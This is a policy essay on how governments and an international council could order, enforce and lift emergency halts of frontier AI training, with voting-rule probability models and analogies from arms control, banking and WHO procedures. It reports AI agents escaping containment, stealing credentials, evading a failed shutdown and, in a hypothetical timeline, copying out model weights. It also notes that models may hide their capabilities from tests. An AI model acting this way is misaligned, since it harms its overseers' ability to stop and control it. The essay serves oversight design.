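Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty in 2023 that would ban AI systems above an agreed amount of computing power. It would also have states write and test emergency response plans and set up new communication channels. Countries could rehearse a stop together and still decide separately whether to carry it out, so they wouldn't need an emergency council. With plans in place, they would spend less time arguing over who had to do what.

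*A Narrow Path*, a later plan that Miotti co-wrote, proposes prohibiting artificial superintelligence for about 20 years. It would also ban systems that can reliably escape human control. Officials could therefore act once a system was able to escape, before it did. But they would have to rely on tests, and a capable model might hide what it can do. An advantage of a cap on computing power is that inspectors can estimate the size of a training run from the chips and time it uses. But a cap would do nothing about a dangerous copy of a model that a developer had already trained.

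These caps would need regular revision. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years a training run at the 10²⁴ limit could reach a capability that originally required nine times as much computing. This matters little for a three-day halt. A halt lasting years would allow increasingly capable models unless states lowered the caps or also restricted research, and MIRI's draft provides for both.

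The most recent official ideas are less ambitious. Guterres mentioned an international institution in September, but no authority over training runs has yet been defined for it. Britain plans to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and is working towards a single set of global principles and standards. The G20 includes both main AI powers and could bring their leaders together, but it has no inspectors and can't make binding law.

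### What the US–China channel can do without a vote

At their September 2026 meeting in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a way for either side to warn the other promptly of serious incidents.

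Neither government has given up any authority, and neither has to stop anything when the other calls. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The meaning of "incident" was also unsettled. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether it would include a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash. The leaders were due to discuss the subject again in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November.

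Still, a direct line could be very useful. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, pointed out that it is unclear how one government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents into sensitive infrastructure wasn't a deliberate attack. Suppose agents from an American training run enter the network of a Chinese power company. An official in Washington could send Beijing the addresses of the servers involved, list the stolen passwords and confirm that the run had stopped. Chinese engineers could check the addresses against their own logs within hours. The logs wouldn't show whether the run had stopped, but a match would be some evidence that the warning was honest.

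The United States and China could also agree to halt training in parallel. Each government might order its developers to stop for 72 hours, under its own law, if the other did the same. This would cover most of the world's frontier training without a treaty or a vote. But both governments would need the legal power to order a halt, and each would have to trust the other or monitor its data centres using satellites and other intelligence.

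A hotline between presidents can't be faster than the developer's own investigation. In July, one wouldn't have helped OpenAI connect the Hugging Face attack with its own agents any sooner. A government may also keep quiet about an incident that embarrasses it, or exaggerate one in the hope that its rival will stop training.

| Body | Main AI powers as members | Access to evidence | Power over computing | Legal force |
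|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | United States and China, both with vetoes | What states choose to provide | Only through states | Can bind all UN members |
| MIRI's Executive Council | United States and China at first | Its own inspectors and monitoring | Monitored chips and training limits | Would bind states that joined |
| Multi-Sovereign organisation | Whichever states joined | Continuous monitoring of its facilities | Most frontier computing, plus off-switches | Would depend on its founding treaty |
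| US–China channel | United States and China | What each side chooses to send | None | No duty to halt |

The options in the first and last rows exist, though the channel is barely set up. The middle two are only proposals, but they are the only ones that would have independent evidence and direct power over computing.

### Would an international council make anyone safer?

The strongest argument for a council is that only the main AI powers acting together can halt training everywhere. A state that stops alone for six months may lose its lead, so it will probably restart early or not stop at all. If its closest rival stops too, that risk largely disappears. The two powers would also have considerable influence over other countries, because the supply of AI chips depends on a few companies. According to MIRI's summary, Nvidia designs most of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes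 them using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A coalition that controlled this supply chain could make it very hard for another country to start a large training run, although chips already delivered would remain a problem.

Supporters can also argue that without a council, a government that believed a rival was about to lose control of a dangerous system, and had no agreed way to stop it, might sabotage or bomb the data centre. A vote that takes two days is slow, but it is better than a missile strike based on a mistaken intelligence report. States with no frontier developers also have an interest in a council. Australia, for example, had no say over the OpenAI run whose agent got into its Medicare portal.

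Opponents raise the serious objection that rivals could use a halt against each other. After the September summit, Trump told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. He may have misjudged China's motives, but a halt favours whoever cheats. Suppose the United States leads by six months and both countries agree to stop for a year. If China secretly continued at half its normal pace, it would make six months of progress and close the gap. The same cheating during a three-day halt would gain it a day and a half.

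A global body could also be slow or captured. Its members might trade votes on AI for votes on tariffs, and its technical staff would probably come from the few companies and governments that understand frontier models. Verification could expose trade secrets. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up America's lead in AI, could leak sensitive information and would create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They think an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would be worse in every respect except the lead, or at least bad enough to justify these drawbacks. Anyone who thinks the danger is much smaller has good reason to reject the agreement.

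Both arguments get stronger as the halt gets longer. For a halt of a few days, national orders and a phone call may be enough, and states would gain little by cheating. In a halt lasting months, each state needs the others to stop too, but states also have more reason to cheat and a greater need for inspectors. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and the American position in September supports his view.

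A more realistic first step is for the United States and China to promise to match each other's provisional halts. They would have to define an incident, name officials who could answer the hotline at any hour, and make sure that each government could legally stop a training run at home. If one government halted its developers' training runs after an AI escaped containment, the other would do the same for 72 hours. They could use that time to compare the evidence and decide whether a longer halt was justified.

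## Setting the voting rule and the deadline

Two governments can settle an extension over the phone, but 15 governments deciding whether to stop a training run need to agree beforehand how many votes a halt requires, how long members have to vote, and what happens if time runs out. No council has this power over AI, so the calculations below use a hypothetical one. Arms control and banking law provide real rules for urgent votes.

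### How many votes should a halt require?

Suppose each of the 15 members decides independently. If a breach is real, a member backs a halt with probability 0.7, and if the alarm is false, with probability 0.1. When a halt requires k votes, its probability is

P(halt) = sum, for j from k to 15, of C(15, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(15 − j)

Here p is 0.7 or 0.1, and C(15, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of 15.

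| Votes required | Chance of halting a real breach | Chance of halting on a false alarm | Average loss per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.9% | 1.3% | $3 million |
| 8 | 95% | 1 in 30,000 | $74 million |
| 9 | 87% | 1 in 350,000 | $194 million |
| 10 | 72% | 1 in 5 million | $413 million |
| 15 | 0.5% | Practically zero | $1.5 billion |

The last column uses the earlier figures for a single run: an alert has about a 7% chance of being real, a needless halt costs $200 million, and missing a real breach costs $20 billion.

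Raising the requirement from five votes to eight nearly eliminates needless halts, which were already rare, but it raises the share of breaches missed from about 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 20. Halting on every alert without a vote would lose $185 million on average, and with these stakes, a council that required nine votes would do slightly worse.

The best number of votes to require changes little with the stakes. If a needless halt costs a hundred times as much, as with a worldwide halt costing $20 billion, the best requirement rises only from five votes to seven. Weak evidence makes more difference. If it leads each member to back a halt in only half of real breaches, a five-vote rule still stops 94% of them, but an eight-vote rule stops 50% and a ten-vote rule 15%.

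### What a veto adds

The UN Security Council also has 15 members and requires nine votes, a rule that would stop 87% of real breaches in this model. If five of the members could veto a halt, and everyone who didn't support it voted against it, all five would have to support it, which has a probability of 0.7^5, or about 17%. At least four of the other ten would also have to support it, but that is 99% likely, so the overall chance of a halt would stay at about 17%.

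In practice, permanent members can abstain instead of vetoing. If half of those who didn't support a halt abstained, the chance of a halt would rise to about 41%. A council of two members who both had to agree, like the one Scher and colleagues want for the United States and China, would halt training in 49% of real breaches and 1% of false alarms.

The veto adds almost nothing to accuracy, because under a nine-vote rule only about 1 in 350,000 false alarms would cause a needless halt anyway. The argument for it is that the main AI powers may refuse to join a council that can outvote them. A reasonable compromise would let them veto a halt of several months but not one of three days.

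### Why members won't vote independently

All these figures assume that 15 members make 15 separate judgments. In practice, they would probably read the same briefing, which might be misleading.

For example, the averages could stay at 0.7 and 0.1 while each member's probability of backing a halt depends on the briefing. In a real breach, two-thirds of briefings are clear, and each member then backs a halt with probability 0.9. The other third are muddled, and the probability falls to 0.3. In a false alarm, one briefing in six is misleading, and each member then backs a halt with probability 0.5. When the briefing isn't misleading, the probability is 0.02.

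| Votes required | Real breach, independent members | Real breach, shared briefing | False alarm, independent members | False alarm, shared briefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.9% | 83% | 1.3% | 16% |
| 8 | 95% | 68% | 1 in 30,000 | 8% |
| 10 | 72% | 67% | 1 in 5 million | 2.5% |
| 15 | 0.5% | 14% | Practically zero | Practically zero |

With a shared briefing, requiring ten votes instead of eight hardly changes the chance of stopping a real breach, because members usually either all see it or all miss it. At the single-run stakes used above, the five-vote rule now loses an average of $284 million per alert, more than halting every time would lose. The best rule would require only two votes, which is close to letting one person order a halt. A council whose members all rely on the same briefing therefore has little advantage over a competent duty officer when speed matters.

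Blocs also make the vote less reliable. If five allied states always vote the same way and the other ten vote independently, an eight-vote rule stops 81% of real breaches instead of 95%. Under a five-vote rule, the bloc can impose a halt by itself, so the share of false alarms that lead to a halt rises from 1.3% to about 10%.

Members may also vote for reasons unrelated to the breach, such as a state's wish to protect its own developer or slow down a rival's. If three members always vote against a halt, the eight-vote rule stops only 72% of real breaches. If three rivals always vote for one, the five-vote rule halts training on 34% of false alarms, compared with 0.4% under the eight-vote rule. A low vote requirement therefore needs another protection against rivals, such as a short time limit.

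Under unanimity, a member's yes vote matters only if the other 14 have all voted yes. If she thinks they voted honestly, she should conclude that 14 people saw good evidence and give less weight to her own doubts. She might then vote for a halt that she thinks is needless. If everyone reasons like this, unanimity will stop more than the 0.5% of real breaches shown in the table, but it will also protect much less against false alarms.

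### Thirty votes in 96 hours

Nuclear arms control offers a detailed model for an urgent international vote. Under the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), any member state can request an inspection if it suspects that another has set off a nuclear explosion. An Executive Council of 51 states then has 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 must vote in favour for the inspection to go ahead. That threshold is higher than a simple majority (26) but lower than the 34 votes required for most substantive decisions.

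Only votes in favour count toward the requirement, so staying away has the same effect as voting no. The accuser and the accused can take part in the discussion but can't vote. If both have seats, the request needs 30 of the other 49 votes, which makes approval somewhat harder.

Under the treaty, a request must rest on data from the treaty's monitoring network, technical information that states have lawfully gathered themselves, or both. The Director-General informs the accused state within six hours and all members within 24, and immediately asks the accused state for an explanation. That state has 72 hours to reply. If it takes the full 72 hours, council members have about a day at most to consider the reply before they must vote.

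Staff prepare for the inspection while the council deliberates, so the work is already under way if the council votes yes. The inspectors must reach the country within six days of the request. If the council doesn't approve the inspection, preparations stop.

Once an inspection is under way, however, the default is to continue. The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days of approval, and they carry on unless a majority of all council members votes within 72 hours to stop them. If the inspectors later recommend ending the inspection, it ends unless two thirds of all members object within 72 hours. An inspection is therefore hard to start and fairly hard for politicians to interrupt, but easy to end once the inspectors want to leave. This pattern is sensible for an AI halt too, because it gives the people examining the evidence more influence as they learn more.

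The 96-hour deadline doesn't transfer as well. Inspectors look for what a suspected nuclear test left behind, but an AI agent may still be acting while the council reads its papers. The treaty's rules are also untried in a real dispute. The treaty is not in force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States, haven't done so.

### Going ahead unless members object

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article puts the burden on those who want to prevent an inspection. Any member state can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of all council members vote against it within 12 hours. They may vote against it only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. The two states concerned don't take part in that decision, and the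 council's deliberations may not delay the inspectors.

On the 15-member council, a similar rule would let a halt proceed unless 12 members opposed it. If everyone voted, four votes for the halt would be enough. The halt would go ahead in 99.99% of real breaches and 5.6% of false alarms.

But absences now have the opposite effect. If each member has a one-in-five chance of being unreachable, the share of false alarms that cause a needless halt rises from 5.6% to 64%, because too few members are available to reject the alarm. A council that adopts this rule has to reach its members quickly or accept many needless halts.

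This default suits an inspection because visiting a site costs much less than closing it. It could also suit a short pause of one training run. It would be a poor way to impose a six-month halt on every developer, because one mistaken request could cost billions of dollars.

The convention relies partly on later penalties to discourage abuse. The council reviews whether the accuser misused its right to request an inspection and, if so, considers whether it should bear some of the cost. The test-ban treaty's council can also suspend an abusive accuser's right to request inspections or serve on the council. Nobody knows how well the chemical weapons procedure would withstand political pressure, because no challenge inspection has ever taken place.

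### Two boards and a Secretary over one weekend

American bank regulators have an emergency voting rule, and they have used it. When a bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, normally has to use the method that costs its insurance fund least. It generally can't protect deposits above the insured limit of $250,000. The law allows an exception when a failure threatens the wider economy. Under *Title 12* of the U.S. Code, two thirds of the FDIC's board and two thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend the exception in writing, and the Treasury Secretary then decides in consultation with the President. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed these conditions in July.

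California's banking regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March 2023. Staff at the FDIC and the Federal Reserve spent the weekend gathering data from banks about withdrawals, and shared their analysis with board members and Treasury officials. The Federal Reserve's board met at 1:30 p.m. on Sunday, in person and by audio and video call, according to the Federal Reserve's *Closed Board Meeting on March 12, 2023* (2023). The FDIC's board met that day from 5:03 to 5:17 p.m., according to the transcript in the FDIC's *Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2023). Its five members, two of whom were at their first meeting, had read the papers beforehand, asked no questions after the staff briefing, and voted unanimously.

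Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approved the exception that day. Treasury, Fed, and FDIC (2023) announced that Silicon Valley Bank's depositors would have access to all their money on Monday. They also announced a similar exception for Signature Bank, which New York's regulator had closed on Sunday.

Needing so many approvals would be an obstacle if officials decided independently. If each of the five FDIC directors, the six Federal Reserve governors then in office and the Secretary had independently backed the exception with probability 0.7, the chance of getting at least four directors, at least four governors and the Secretary would have been about 28%. Both boards were unanimous, according to GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a review by Congress's auditors. Shared evidence probably explains much of the agreement, although officials may also avoid calling a Sunday meeting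 unless they expect to win the vote.

The unanimity therefore doesn't show that the decision was right, and the results don't settle the question either. GAO found that the rescue likely helped prevent further instability, but couldn't separate its effect from that of an emergency lending programme the Federal Reserve announced at the same time.

The speed came largely from preparation. The boards already existed, their members knew the subject, and the law specified what they had to find. They also had a deadline, because banks would open on Monday. An AI council would have none of these advantages unless its members created them in advance.

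The FDIC's board also authorised staff to act if First Republic Bank closed that weekend, but the bank stayed open and the authority wasn't needed. The FDIC's *Minutes of the March 12, 2023 Special Meeting* (2023) also record that no transaction involving the banks could go ahead without another two-thirds vote. An AI council could similarly approve a wider halt in advance, to take effect only if investigators find the same flaw at a second company, and then vote again on whether to keep it in place.

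| Decision | Votes needed | Time allowed | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban inspection | 30 of 51 in favour | 96 hours | No inspection |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Three quarters of the council to stop it | 12 hours | The inspection goes ahead |
| Bank-rescue exception | Two thirds of each board, then the Treasury Secretary | None in law, but a weekend in practice | The least-cost rule applies |

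### Designing the council's rules

Attendance can matter as much as the voting threshold. If each of the 15 members has a one-in-five chance of being unreachable, an eight-vote rule that counts absent members as voting no stops only 68% of real breaches, down from 95% with full attendance. The five-vote rule still stops 98%. A separate quorum would make this worse, because members who opposed a halt could prevent a decision by staying away. Requiring a fixed number of yes votes already serves the purpose of a quorum, since it prevents too small a group from acting.

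When states involved in a case can't vote, the number of votes required should fall slightly. Otherwise, excluding them to remove biased votes would make every halt harder to approve. With two members excluded, an eight-vote rule stops 83% of real breaches, while a seven-vote rule stops 94%.

Members should be able to vote remotely, as one FDIC director did by video in 2023. But during an AI intrusion, a message from a delegate's account might not come from the delegate. OpenAI's agents had stolen hundreds of credentials by the time staff stopped them in July. The council could require a call to a number on file and a code that members keep offline, and could use a network with no connection to the company under investigation.

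Each state also needs a delegate on duty, with an alternate, who can vote without calling the capital. Otherwise, a foreign minister who is asleep or on a plane could delay a three-day halt. The test-ban treaty allows representatives to bring alternates and advisers, but that doesn't give them authority to decide. Governments will reasonably resist giving a diplomat this power for longer halts. A workable rule would let delegates approve halts of up to 72 hours themselves and require instructions from home for anything longer.

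The evidence file should have fixed contents and a fixed closing time. For an escaped agent, it might include the original alert, the network and access logs, a record of the agent's assigned task, the developer's explanation, and a list of what is still unknown. Evidence that arrives later can justify another vote, but it shouldn't postpone the current one. Otherwise, a developer can delay the vote by continuing to submit documents.

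The council can also make its members' judgments more independent. One team could assess the developer's logs while another assessed the cloud provider's records without seeing the first team's assessment. Each member could then write down an estimate of the probability of a breach before any discussion. These steps would reduce the damage from one bad briefing. Members could still vote in their national interest, but they would be under pressure to explain a vote that contradicted their own estimate.

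The default when members don't reach a decision should depend on how much harm it could do before anyone corrects it. Stopping is the better default for a few days while members gather evidence. A halt lasting months should lapse unless members renew it, so that nobody can prolong it by blocking a vote. Every default also needs a deadline, because otherwise the side that prefers the current situation can win by prolonging the debate.

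Under these choices, an officer acts first and the council confirms. A duty officer can immediately order a 72-hour halt of one run on the low standard of evidence for a provisional halt. The order lapses unless the council confirms it. Five votes could extend the halt by another 72 hours, but eight would be needed for 30 days. Rivals could exploit the five-vote requirement, as the 34% figure showed, but they would gain only three extra days. The officer can't repeat the order without new evidence, so she can't string short halts into a long one.

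### One alert under two designs

In a hypothetical case, a monitor at an AI company flags unusual traffic at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. The traffic comes from an agent in a training run that has found an unapproved route to the internet. The staff on duty think it is probably a backup and let the run continue, but an hour later they report the alert to the international council.

In the council-first design, training continues until eight members vote to stop it, and the council has 96 hours to decide, as under the test-ban treaty. In the officer-first design, the duty officer can act at once. The model's weights are two terabytes, and the agent can send data out at 20 megabytes per second without setting off another alarm, so a full copy takes about 28 hours.

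| Hours after the alert | Council first | Officer first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company reports the alert | The company reports the alert |
| 2 | The council's staff ask the company's government to explain the traffic | The officer orders a 72-hour halt |
| 3 | The agent searches for passwords | The company ends the run and closes the route |
| 10 | The agent gains access to the weights and starts copying them | Investigators are reading the logs |
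| 25 | All members have received the request | The evidence file goes to all members |
| 38 | A complete copy is on an outside server | Investigators find that the agent had been looking for the weights |
| 60 | Members are still waiting for the explanation | Ten members vote to extend the halt by 30 days |
| 74 | The explanation arrives | The original order would have lapsed now |
| 97 | Ten members vote for a halt | The run remains stopped |

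Both councils reach the correct decision with the same number of votes. But the council-first halt comes 59 hours after the agent finishes copying the weights, and stopping the run does not affect the copy.

A shorter deadline would help. If the council had to vote within 12 hours of the report, it would decide at hour 13, when the agent had sent out about 11% of the weights. A partial copy is much less useful than a whole one. But members would have to vote on a Saturday afternoon, knowing little more than the officer knew at hour 2. If the limited evidence meant that each member recognised a real breach only half the time, the eight-vote rule would have a 50% chance of stopping the run.

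Suppose the traffic was a backup, and the company proves it at hour 30. In the council-first design, the company's government passes on the proof and the request is dropped, so the run loses no time. In the officer-first design, the officer lifts the 28-hour halt at hour 31. At $5 million a day, the delay costs about $6 million.

With about 12.5 false alerts for each real one, needless pauses cost about $73 million per real breach. Having the officer act first is the better design if stopping a real breach early prevents, on average, more than $73 million in damage after subtracting the cost of that halt. A stolen frontier model could easily do more damage than that. The case for having the officer act first is weaker if the company has already paused the run itself, because the officer's order then adds little.

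The officer could also make the opposite mistake, accepting the backup explanation at hour 2 and doing nothing. The officer-first design would then lose its whole advantage. Any three council members should therefore be able to call an urgent vote even if she declines to act, and she should have to send the council the alert and her reasons within the hour.

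## Carrying out the halt, reviewing it and lifting it

Whoever orders a halt has to specify whether it covers one training run, every run at one developer, or every run anywhere above a certain amount of computing power. The right scope depends on the cause. If somebody misconfigured one server, stopping the run that used it is enough. But if a developer's training method rewards agents for probing their limits, the developer's other runs probably have the same problem.

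A worldwide halt can be excessive even when a flaw affects software that the whole industry uses. OpenAI found such a flaw this autumn while testing its own defences. It was in Brotli, a common tool for compressing data, and could let attackers run their own code on affected systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Developers could fix the problem by installing a corrected version, so a private warning to each of them would have achieved nearly as much as a worldwide halt, with far less disruption.

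An order that halts training above a computing threshold should count all the computing that has gone into a model, because developers train models in stages. Suppose an order stops all runs above 10²⁵ operations. A company has already used 5 × 10²⁵ operations on pretraining and is now doing reinforcement learning that will take another 10²⁴. If the order counts only the new run, training continues, even though this is the stage in which agents use tools.

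### What "pause" meant in 2026

AI companies announced several pauses in 2026, and they had little in common.

| Pause | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, right after the July attack | Frontier models in research clusters, if a run could execute code or reach the internet through tools | Lifted one workload at a time |
| OpenAI, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
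| OpenAI, also in August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, in the summer | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, in September | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference with its most capable models | 11 days |

Forlini reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued throughout OpenAI's August pause. OpenAI postponed the largest run, which hadn't started yet. The hold ended on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's pause followed two incidents that it had reported in late July, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

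September's pause was the widest, because it also covered inference. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI as defining tool use "broadly". The pause ended on 1 October, when OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal inference with its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October.

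A binding order would have to be much more precise than these announcements. It should list the models, the stages of training, the clusters and any exceptions. One sensible exception is research into what went wrong, because investigators may need to run the model. In August, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first. A developer could describe ordinary research as safety work, so somebody outside the research team should approve each exception.

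### Stopping the run

OpenAI noticed the September escape quickly but took hours to stop it. During training, a model exploited a configuration error in DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and reached the live internet. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for two and a half hours after the alert.

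If this was a highest-priority alert, the run should have ended about two hours earlier under OpenAI's 30-minute rule. At the 20 megabytes per second in the earlier example, an agent could have sent out 180 gigabytes between the alert and the stop, or 9% of a two-terabyte model.

Pressing one button is seldom enough, because agents may have started processes on other machines. A reasonable sequence would be:

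1. Cut the affected machines off from every network.
2. Copy their memory, logs and weights to storage that nobody can alter.
3. End the training jobs and anything the agents started elsewhere.
4. Cancel every credential the agents held or could have read.
5. Search for copies of the weights, inside the company and outside.
6. Move any essential service that depends on the model to a fallback.

Cutting the network comes first because it stops data from leaving without turning off the machines. Switching off the power would erase whatever is in memory, including evidence of what the agents were doing. But if agents control the network equipment, staff should cut the power anyway.

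Cancelling credentials can take longer than ending the jobs. A developer can cancel only the credentials it issued, so after a break-in like July's it has to ask other companies to cancel theirs. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommended temporary credentials in May, according to CyberMaterial. These would limit the damage because many would expire before a thief could use them.

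Investigators need the weights to rerun the model and find out why it misbehaved, so the developer should keep them. It can reduce the risk of theft by encrypting the weights, storing them offline and requiring two people to open them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI now recommends write-once storage for agents' transcripts. This would have helped investigators, who had to work out whether agents had tampered with July's logs.

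A halted model may also have influenced other models, because developers use one model to write training data for another or to grade its answers. Suppose an agent that has learned to hunt for passwords also graded 50,000 answers for a second model. Stopping the agent's training would not fix the second model, which may have learned to give answers that a bad grader rewards. OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace all such uses, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. With a record of them, an official could extend the order to the second run without stopping everything else.

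None of these steps disables a copy of the weights that has already left the developer's systems, because the copy works without the original. The developer can ask the hosting company to switch the copy off, or ask the police to seize the machine. If the thief took an encrypted file without the key, the copy is useless, so staff should quickly check who had access to the key.

The fallback in step 6 matters little when only training stops, but a lot when the order covers inference. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise drastic measures if they know the side effects will be manageable. For example, an official would be more willing to switch off a model that screens bank payments for fraud if the banks had already practised using an older model for a day.

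### Testing the stop and checking it from outside

September's failed shutdown is the best argument for practising shutdowns. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop and then checks that the agent has stopped acting and can no longer reach any system. The drill has to include agents working in teams. An agent may acknowledge the instruction convincingly while the software around it still lets it use its tools, or while another agent carries on with its task.

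It takes many drills to show that a shutdown system is reliable. A system that fails one time in ten would still pass 30 drills in a row about 4% of the time. So 30 straight successes are decent evidence that the failure rate is below 10%, but showing with similar confidence that it is below 1% would take about 300 straight successes. Automating the drills and running them on small, harmless training runs makes that number practical, although a large cluster could still fail in ways that a small one doesn't.

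The NCSC's interim advice on AI agents, published on 20 August, recommends that organisations keep an emergency shutdown capability, log what agents do, and make each action traceable to a particular system or user, CIR Magazine reports. If 50 agents share one account, staff can't cut off one without cutting off the rest. The earlier guidance from May also recommends deciding before deployment who has the authority to shut an agent down, which OpenAI was still settling after July.

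This is sound advice for the organisation running the agents, but an outsider who wants to confirm a stop needs other evidence. DIGIT reports that the August advice is aimed mainly at those who build environments for agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it.

If a cluster's electricity use suddenly drops from 100 megawatts to 30, most of its chips are probably idle. But the company may use the spare chips to serve customers, which keeps power use high even though training has stopped. Pretraining is still fairly easy to recognise from inside the data centre, because thousands of chips exchange data in step. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise, because the model spends much of its time generating text and actions, as it does for customers. An outsider would therefore find it difficult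 to verify an order that stops reinforcement learning but allows inference, like OpenAI's August pause. Stopping everything on a named cluster is cruder but much easier to check.

An inspector can also use a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer computes the hash at the moment of the halt and gives it to the inspector, who checks that training resumes from the same file. A developer that had secretly kept training would have to discard the progress or explain the mismatch. The hash can't reveal a second copy being trained elsewhere, so the inspector also needs a list of the company's other clusters and its bills from cloud providers.

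### Off-switches built into chips

Some proposals, including the Multi-Sovereign plan with its shared remote off-switches, would let an outside authority stop the hardware itself. One version would send chips a signed command to stop. Another would give each chip a licence to run for a limited time, so an authority could halt training by not renewing the licence.

A licence can stop a chip even if someone has disconnected it from the internet, because the chip needs a renewed licence to keep running. With a one-week licence, chips would run for an average of three and a half days after the authority stopped renewing their licences. With a one-hour licence, they would stop within an hour, but an hour's outage at the licensing office would also stop chips that nobody meant to halt.

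The main danger is that someone could steal the key for the stop command and use it to shut down data centres around the world. A capable AI agent might be able to do this. In August 2025, David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued that kill switches in chips would be a gift to hackers. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in a chip it sold there. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Buyers abroad would be reluctant to rely on chips that a rival government could switch off.

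Splitting the key among several keyholders reduces the risk of a hijack. If each key has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year and one key is enough to issue the command, the chance of a hijack is also 2%. If the command requires three keys out of five and the thefts are independent, the chance falls to about 1 in 13,000. The thefts may not be independent if all five keyholders use the same software, because one flaw could expose every key. Splitting the key also makes the switch more likely to work in a real emergency. If each keyholder independently has a 20% chance of being unreachable, a single-key switch fails 20% of the time and the split one only about 6%.

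Most chips already in data centres would lack such a switch, and replacing enough of them to cover most training would take years. Until then, an official is better off relying on a named person at each data centre who can cut the power and has practised doing it.

### What the person who orders a halt owes everyone else

Courts may review an order, as they could under the AI Kill Switch Act, but a company could lose months of work first. The authority should therefore have duties that start on the day of the order.

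Whoever decides on the halt should give written reasons within 24 hours, even if they fill only a page. They should include the alert, the definition or threshold it met, the estimated probability of a breach, and what evidence would change the decision. If a council voted, the record should show each member's vote and any dissenter's reasons. A dissent written at the time is far more useful than one remembered a year later, because nobody can adjust it to fit what happened.

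The public should see this record after a fixed delay, so that no one can cite "security reasons" to hide an embarrassing order forever. Immediate publication could help attackers. In the Brotli case, the developers had fixed the underlying error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. Publishing the flaw before that release would have exposed every user. A reasonable rule would be to publish the order within 30 days and withhold unfixed flaws for at most 90 days, a common limit in security research.

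An independent team should then review every halt longer than three days. Aviation offers a good model. Hassan Shahidi, who runs the Flight Safety Foundation, explained in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* that air accident investigations aim to prevent a recurrence and leave blame to others. Engineers will speak more freely to a team that doesn't assign blame. A separate inquiry must judge whether the official abused her power, because otherwise witnesses will treat the review as a trial.

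Compensation is harder, but without it, a developer that expects a ruinous halt whenever it reports a doubtful alert will report fewer of them. South Africa's experience with COVID-19 illustrates the risk. When its scientists reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days, and the South African government complained that they were punishing it for detecting the variant quickly.

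Under full compensation, a company could be careless with its logs because taxpayers would pay for the resulting uncertainty. An official worried about her budget might also hesitate to order a halt. At $5 million a day, a needless 72-hour halt costs $15 million, so with 12.5 false alerts for each real one, paying for all the false ones would cost about $188 million per real breach. One compromise is to pay nothing for the first 72 hours, then cover direct costs from the fourth day if the alarm was false. A company whose own missing logs caused the doubt would get nothing.

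Every order should also expire automatically, so that an official can't prolong one simply by ignoring it.

### How the WHO declares an emergency and ends it

The World Health Organization (WHO) has been declaring international emergencies on incomplete evidence for years. Under the International Health Regulations (2005), its Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". He must consult the affected country and seek advice from an Emergency Committee of outside experts, but neither the country nor the committee can veto his decision.

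A declaration comes with temporary recommendations to governments, for example about travel. These expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them after asking the committee for advice.

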